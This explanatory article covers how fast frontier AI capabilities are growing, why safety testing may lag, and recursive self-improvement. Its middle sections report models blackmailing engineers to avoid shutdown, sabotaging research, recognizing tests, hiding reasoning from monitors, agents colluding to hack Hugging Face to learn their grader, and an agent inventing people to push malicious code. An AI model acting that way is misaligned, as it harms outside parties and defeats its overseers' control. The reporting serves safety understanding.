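# Why AI safety researchers worry about fast capability gains, and how the public has received their warnings

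## What capability gains are and how their speed is measured

AI safety researchers study how to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Many of them warn that AI systems are gaining abilities faster than people can learn to test, understand and govern them. The warnings have alarmed some of the public, while others have dismissed them as hype. The dispute rests on a claim about how fast AI abilities are growing, which researchers measure in several ways, with results that do not fully agree.

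A capability is anything an AI system can do, whether helpful or harmful, such as translating a contract, proving a theorem or breaking into a bank's network. A capability gain is an increase in what a system can do. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many now work as AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little human supervision. An agent might write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Alignment can lag behind capability, since a very capable system may pursue the wrong aim very well. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

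Some AI safety researchers work for the companies that build frontier models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the investors and customers who pay for capability gains also pay their salaries. Governments fund others through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and grants to universities. Nonprofits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which produced the best-known measurements of speed, depend heavily on donations, but even their independence has limits. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the nonprofit study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, but kept the right to redact anything non-public. It then redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions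 and disclose that there were redactions.

### Time horizons

A score of 70% on an exam is weak evidence of what a model could do in an office, and scores can't rise above 100%. In March 2025, METR introduced an alternative measure, the time horizon, which is expressed in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person.

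METR first pays people to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, with extra pay for speed or success. In the original study, according to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a person failed by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running past eight hours. METR measured each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n times), which keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure. Twelve language models released between 2019 and 2025 then attempted the same tasks. They had no time limit and a generous allowance of text, so they could fail only by giving a wrong answer.

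The next step is to fit a curve for each model. Its chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and METR describes the fall with a logistic curve, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and β come from the fit. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β describes how steeply success drops around that point. The curve also gives an 80% time horizon, h × 4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of h when β = 1. In that case, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would reach 80% success only on tasks that take humans two hours or less.

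The hours in a model's time horizon stand for the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works on it. A model with a horizon of eight hours might finish an eight-hour task in a fraction of that time.

When METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, the points lie close to an exponential curve:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/T)

H0 is the horizon at the start, t the time that has passed and T the doubling time. The result depends heavily on T. Suppose a model starts with a horizon of two hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it reaches about 22 hours after two years, or roughly half a working week. If it doubles every four months, it doubles six times in those two years and reaches 128 hours, more than three working weeks.

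Both values come from the real debate. The first study found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the task set from 170 to 228, reproduced that long-run figure (196 days) but found faster recent growth, with a doubling every 131 days counting from 2023 and every 89 days counting from 2024. The newest version, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is a METR report from November that covers much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays its main results from the news outlet The Information: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

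The speed has surprised people whose job is to forecast it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By early March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached at least 16 hours, according to the online summary *METR Benchmarking*. A working week is about 40 hours, so GPT-6 Astra is near the top of her January range with weeks left in the year.

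| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | emptysqua.re |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | METR |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | METR |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours | *METR Benchmarking* |
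| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | Faisal |

The individual entries are less reliable than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation. Plausible systematic errors in those timings moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The formula suggests why, since multiplying every human time by the same factor changes H0 but not T. A proportional error that grows with task length could also change T, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out. For example, if METR's most skilled people tended to take the hardest tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they should.

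Estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR moved to its larger set, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which by itself made recent progress look faster. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models crossed that easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so the scale probably accounts for some of the apparent speed of those years. This objection applies less to the growth since then, from one hour to a working week.

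Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures and found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three, including METR's horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

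That pattern looks like a shift to a faster pace, which need not mean that progress will keep accelerating. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread of comments that its pseudonymous author has kept up since 2024, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold, once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic benefited from the new training method a year later than OpenAI did. Anyone who watches only the leading model at each moment sees two accelerations in a row and may expect a third. The data are sparse, and it is hard to tell a single late speed-up at one company from the start of a longer acceleration.

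### Pretraining loss

Time horizons depend on a chosen set of tasks. The companies have another measure, which they mostly kept private until November 2026.

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards: the model attempts problems, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Pretraining loss is a score for the first stage only. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Show the model the opening of a sentence and look up the probability it gave to the word that really comes next. Take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every token in a test text, and average the results:

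L = −(1/N) × (ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN)

A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own record and argued that rival developers should track the same quantity. He reasoned that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. (A good predictor is also a good compressor, because text that a model can guess takes less space to store.) He wrote that publishing gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

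overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These are small numbers with small gaps between them, and it helps to turn them back into probabilities. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to giving the correct next token a typical probability of 37%. For 0.91 the figure is 40%, and for 0.76 it is 47%.

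In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's models, which the company had measured on a fixed sample of its own code. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After a break in February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would have suggested a slowdown. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once loss enters a window of about 0.68 to 0.70. A fall from 0.76 to about 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

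The factor of seven is a rough estimate. METR's own range runs from four to ten depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), and the whole record contains 13 models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports his doubt but does not endorse it. It also notes that OpenAI admitted the test sample was small, and mentions a concern that the company changed how it splits text into tokens partway through the series.

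gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an unexciting explanation that METR's analysis arguably should have put first. OpenAI had, by common account, failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Once it fixed the problem, two years of accumulated research arrived together, and the company had spare computing power waiting to be used. The steep line would then be a catch-up, and catch-ups end. Anthropic's record gives this some support. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, in part because it had kept declining through the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Less than a year of data after the break cannot settle whether OpenAI has a new permanent rate or is recovering from an old failure.

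The break is also puzzling because neither of two broader scores, the ECI and METR's own capability index, shows a break at that point. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they reason using long stretches of their own output, and that this skill can raise test results with little change in loss.

OpenAI's earlier models fit that idea. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, so that almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, makes this a central objection: loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, sets out the figures, with capability on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

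| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their capability scores span 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but scores lower than either reasoning model. Kaplan also objects that a developer could shift its loss figure by changing the training mix or the format of the test. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has its own preferences about which measure the industry should adopt. Still, the table uses OpenAI's models, and it is strong evidence that loss can miss years of progress in what developers build from a pretrained model.

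### Compute and algorithms

Two things push these curves. One is compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, which developers count in operations. The other is better algorithms, a loose term for improved model designs, training methods and choices of data that get more out of each operation. A common way to combine them is to multiply:

effective compute = operations × efficiency

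*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. If that is right, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take a sixth as many operations a year later and one thirty-sixth as many after two years. A company that still used 10^26 operations per training run after two years could train a model that would have needed 3.6 × 10^27 at the old efficiency.

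Kaplan's insider account supports this view. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He also wrote that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Outsiders cannot check this in detail, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in appearing to get more from less compute. But Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR staff member, writing in a personal capacity, who also sees gains in compute efficiency as a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

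Compute and algorithms are not fully separate factors, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments that use compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a shortage of chips would slow progress on both factors. The distinction still matters to outsiders tracking the pace of progress, because a government can count chips and power stations, while a better training method may exist only in a company's code. AI systems can also help find such methods, which is the start of the loop researchers call recursive self-improvement.

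### What the measures miss

Once models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, a better model scores about the same as a worse one. METR's tasks were approaching this point by early 2026. Most of the original ones had taken people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged in calling for much longer ones. The larger set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. This is why the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Mythos Preview was at the upper end of what the tasks could measure, so its result was given as "at least" 16 hours. Longer tasks raise this limit, but someone has to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one, and models improve in the meantime. METR also warns on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier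 AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, that it may skip some models because of limited capacity.

Test tasks are also tidier than real work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning works best on such problems. SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, counts a software fix as correct if it passes automatic tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that the people who maintain the software rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed, either for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions.

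METR's November 2026 update also tested models on open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said he was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended work. Choosing what to investigate next is also open-ended, so these results are probably the most important qualification to the week-long horizon.

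The writer Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by comparing benchmark-based horizons at 80% success with what OpenAI and Google have disclosed about AI use inside their own companies. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and he argues that the gap is growing. He converted his benchmark figures from the ECI rather than using direct METR measurements, so the conversion may explain part of the ratio. Even if it explained most of the ratio, a large gap would remain. A one-week horizon on METR's chart refers to well-specified work, completed at a success rate few employers would accept.

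The last difficulty is that even a well-measured trend may not show how useful a system is in practice. Imagine a job of 100 steps in which any single mistake ruins the result. A system that errs on 10% of steps will almost never finish it. With an error rate of 1% it succeeds 37% of the time, and with 0.1% it succeeds 90% of the time. Each improvement cuts errors tenfold, but an employer would see no benefit for years and then a large one suddenly. A score can also climb steadily while the work is still held up by something the test never covered, such as a client's approval or a laboratory result.

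OpenAI's record is similar. Its loss curve is a series of small decimals, and a model began to produce new mathematics when its loss was somewhere near 0.76. When the figures came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about advanced AI, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

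## Why safety work can fall behind capability gains

Someone has to test each new frontier model, find out why it behaves as it does and correct what is wrong. If new models arrive faster than people can do this, unsolved problems carry over into later models, which can do more damage. According to the central argument of AI safety researchers, fast capability gains are therefore dangerous only if safety work progresses more slowly.

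Suppose that examining a model properly takes six months, that examiners can study only one model at a time, and that a company releases a new model every four months. In two years the company releases six models and the examiners finish four. The delay between a model's release and the end of its examination also grows, from six months for the first model to a year for the fourth, which by then has two successors in use. If the examiners instead always turned to the newest model, two of the six would go unexamined, and every result would still describe a model that already had a successor.

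These figures are made up, and they assume that examination does not speed up. A second team would remove the backlog, and so would tools that cut the work to four months. But examination could also get slower, because examiners have more to check when a model can do more. METR, for example, has needed longer test tasks. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the leading horizon will roughly triple during a six-month examination.

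The arithmetic also takes for granted that examiners find the faults that are there, and that corrections last.

### Abilities that appear between tests

A test covers a model at one moment, with one set of tools. Afterwards, users may connect the model to new tools or run hundreds of copies together, and the developer may already be using a stronger model internally. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes a break-in of July 2026 mainly to a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A company that tests models only before release would not have tested that prototype.

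Some new abilities also make models harder to examine. Examiners read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but this works less well as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes the plans of the Anthropic team that studies models' inner workings. He reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This kind of capability gain slows safety work because examiners lose an easy method and need a harder one that reads the model's internal activity.

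### Models that recognize a test

When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from December of that year, attributes the drop to the model having become much better at recognizing tests, where it chose the most ethical action. Anthropic's researchers then identified a pattern of internal activity associated with recognizing a test and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. This only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the rate in ordinary use may not be 8% either, but the original score was clearly a poor guide to how the model would behave outside a test.

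A model can also recognize a test without writing anything about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues found such cases in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Their tool uses two copies of a model. One describes a piece of the model's internal activity in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activity closely matches the original. This does not guarantee that the description is true, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

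In both cases the researchers caught the problem, which is encouraging, but each time they needed a specialized technique in addition to the ordinary tests. If examiners must first check whether a model is behaving naturally, they will need more time per model, unless the new tools save them time elsewhere.

### Training that fixes only familiar situations

Once examiners have found a fault, the developer has to remove it through training. The most detailed public evidence on how well this works comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer but published some unflattering results. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a fault in the Claude 4 models. In fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

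The researchers attributed the fault mostly to safety training that had fallen behind what the models could do. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chat, with no tools for the model to use. It had worked well enough while people mainly chatted with models, but it did not prepare the models to act as agents.

The obvious remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas much like those in the test. The team compared several versions of this approach with quite different training data, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice.

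| Training data | Amount | Misaligned behaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals that also give ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last two rows look equally good on the test, but the model trained on advice did best in a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misalignment in audits that the training had not targeted. Anthropic had used some of this training on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues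 call this method risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

The team also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AI systems behaving well. This training carried over better, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% even though the stories weren't about blackmail. One likely reason is that when safety training gives a model no guidance, it falls back on what it learned from the text it was first trained on, which includes a lot of science fiction about bad machines.

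In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, but the models ended up with different values because they had first been trained on different documents about their intended behaviour. Such documents give developers another way to improve alignment, but the result also means that good examples alone do not determine what a model will learn from them.

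Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier paper, in which Kutasov and colleagues worked with older models and showed that the effects of some training data carry over much better than others. Even with the better data, a developer can't assume that the result will hold in untested situations.

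### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. In its first account, reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI said it had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

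Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. OpenAI did not pay them, though it could redact non-public information from what they published. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored their work. They attacked mainly to learn how that program operated. In their written reasoning, they described the attack as unethical and outside the task, but they joined because it would help the other agents.

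The group could do things that its members could not do alone. Wijk and colleagues judged that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the same results, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that the others could learn from. Testing agents one at a time would miss this kind of ability.

The harm was small compared with the scale of the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and that the agents also got into other outside parties' systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He competes with OpenAI and was arguing that the incident was alarming, so he had no reason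 to play the damage down. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could take over computers across the internet. The incident makes the misalignment in that scenario believable, but it can't confirm the timing.

The breach also doesn't fit the two-rates argument neatly. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a team at OpenAI saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. So the company noticed the problem in time but failed to act on it. Examining models for longer does not help if nobody stops when a problem is found, although a less hurried schedule might have made stopping easier. Axios' *The 5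 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI afterwards slowed frontier development while it strengthened its safeguards.

### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included such actions.

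In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

AISI's setup had helped to cause this. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters against misuse, and in some runs a faulty task description made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means. But the agent sometimes behaved the same way when it had all the instructions it needed. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This is a small example of the two-rates argument, since AISI's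 precautions did not keep up with the models even though its job is to track such changes.

The claim that Mythos 5 took the exercise for a game looks like a weak defence of its attacks, and a model that attacks whenever it can convince itself that nobody is real is not safe to leave unsupervised with an internet connection. The investigators tested the claim by replaying the exercise in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, though less strongly. AISI (2026) adds that the attack rate did not fall when the researchers told the model that its target was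 a real person with no part in the exercise.

Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater test awareness explains the drop in attacks. Until someone can separate these explanations, the lower attack rate is only weak evidence that the newer models are safer.

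### Can safety work speed up?

The weakest part of the two-rates argument is its assumption that examination stays at the same speed, because capable models can do much of the work. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases and had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. A person reading one transcript a minute, eight hours a day, would need more than 50 years to read them all. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe.

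AI models can also help correct alignment failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery of the user. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a model for about half an hour and used the benchmark scores to improve it. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve the results. The gains also held on a benchmark that the agents had not trained for, in longer behavioural audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This partly answers the worry that training only fixes familiar situations. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme hosted the study, presents such automation in *Automated researchers can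 reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) as a way for safety research to keep pace.

If results like these carry over to frontier models, the six months in the example could shrink a great deal. But Chen and colleagues deliberately chose ten failures that already had benchmarks, so the agents could always measure their progress. They cite a warning that automated researchers can be dangerous where people can't reliably check the work. There was no standard benchmark for hundreds of agents conspiring against the program that graded them. Someone has to notice a new kind of fault before an agent can train it away, and designing new evaluations was among the open-ended tasks at which models did badly in METR's November tests. For now, AI help probably speeds up the repair of known faults more than the discovery of unknown ones. It also speeds up the building of new models, so whether safety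 work falls behind depends on which speeds up more.

### What would extra time buy?

The other way to close the gap is to slow the capability gains. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei asks developers to do this without halting training altogether. He thinks the idea "made little sense" when campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, because researchers could have done little with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment risks would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn from today's models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, and he believes that even a year or two more before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

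The record of 2026 supports part of this. Researchers discovered the blackmail fault when they put models to work as agents, and studying a 2023 chatbot would not have shown how 1,200 agents behave once they find each other. Amodei does have a commercial interest in the question, however. In March 2023 Anthropic had no model as strong as OpenAI's GPT-4, and a pause at that level would have kept it behind. Anthropic is now among the leaders, and he writes that developers would keep their commercial advantage under coordinated pacing.

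The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and proposed how to use the time. Developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, with outside auditors checking compliance, while governments built up regulators and funded safety research. Little of this required a more capable model to study. Amodei's own first step, outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, is close to what the letter asked for three and a half years earlier.

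Supporters of an early pause can also point out that his argument could justify waiting indefinitely, because a later model would always teach researchers more. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger judged most models of late 2025 "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. If the hardest problems appear only in systems that do not exist yet, waiting for better models to study means doing the research when mistakes would do the most harm.

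A pause also helps safety work less if capability research continues in the meantime. If gw is right that OpenAI's jump in early 2026 was a catch-up, halting only large training runs could also end in a burst of capability gains, just as examiners were catching up.

Amodei is probably right that much of the technical work on alignment had to wait for models capable enough to fail in ways worth studying. But a good deal of what failed in the summer of 2026 did not have to wait for such models. AISI had no monitoring built to watch its agents while they worked, and OpenAI had an alert that did not lead anyone to stop the evaluation. People could have started on both problems in 2023.

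## AI systems that help build better AI systems

A model that is good at AI research can help build its successor, which may then be even better at it. This loop, called recursive self-improvement, is the main reason some researchers expect capability gains to become much faster than any trend measured so far.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote about this idea in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last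 invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good's argument has a gap. Each new machine might be harder to design than the last, and if the difficulty grows faster than the designers' ability, progress slows and there is no intelligence explosion. He also assumes a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything. The current version of the argument needs only AI systems that can do the work of an AI company's own staff, who write code, run experiments and decide what to try next. Such systems could be bad at most other jobs and still improve their successors. The process can also begin gradually, with AI doing a growing share of the research and people doing the rest.

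### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Each improvement gives the company AI systems that are better at research, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so the next one takes more work. The balance between these effects is measured by a number usually called r, which is how many times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software quality is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power.

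Suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling software quality also doubles the speed of that research. To double quality once more, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. The AI researchers now work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones go like this:

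| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |

Above r = 1 the loop feeds itself and accelerates. Below 1 progress continues, but ever more slowly.

Progress at r = 2 cannot continue indefinitely. The tenth doubling would take about 16 days and the twentieth about 12 hours, and the formula implies infinitely many doublings within the first 41 months. Long before then, it would have a doubling take less time than the experiments needed to find it. Any given chip also presumably limits how much a program can get out of it, and r has to fall as software approaches that limit. Even explosive growth would therefore end, though it could end far above the level of present systems.

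Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and roughly 1.4 for computer vision in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research nonprofit, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). That range allows for nearly any outcome. The middle value implies fairly gentle acceleration, since at r = 1.2 the pace of progress doubles only after six doublings, or about four and a half years if the first doubling takes 12 months. The estimates also come from a period when people did the research and usually got more chips as their numbers grew, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from the people.

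### What the companies report about their own research

The model assumes that AI does all the research, but in 2026 AI did only part of it. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish figures on how much. Both companies sell coding agents, so impressive figures are good advertising, although both have also used them to argue for caution.

In its September 2026 report *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. This ratio measures how much the agents worked, but not how useful their work was.

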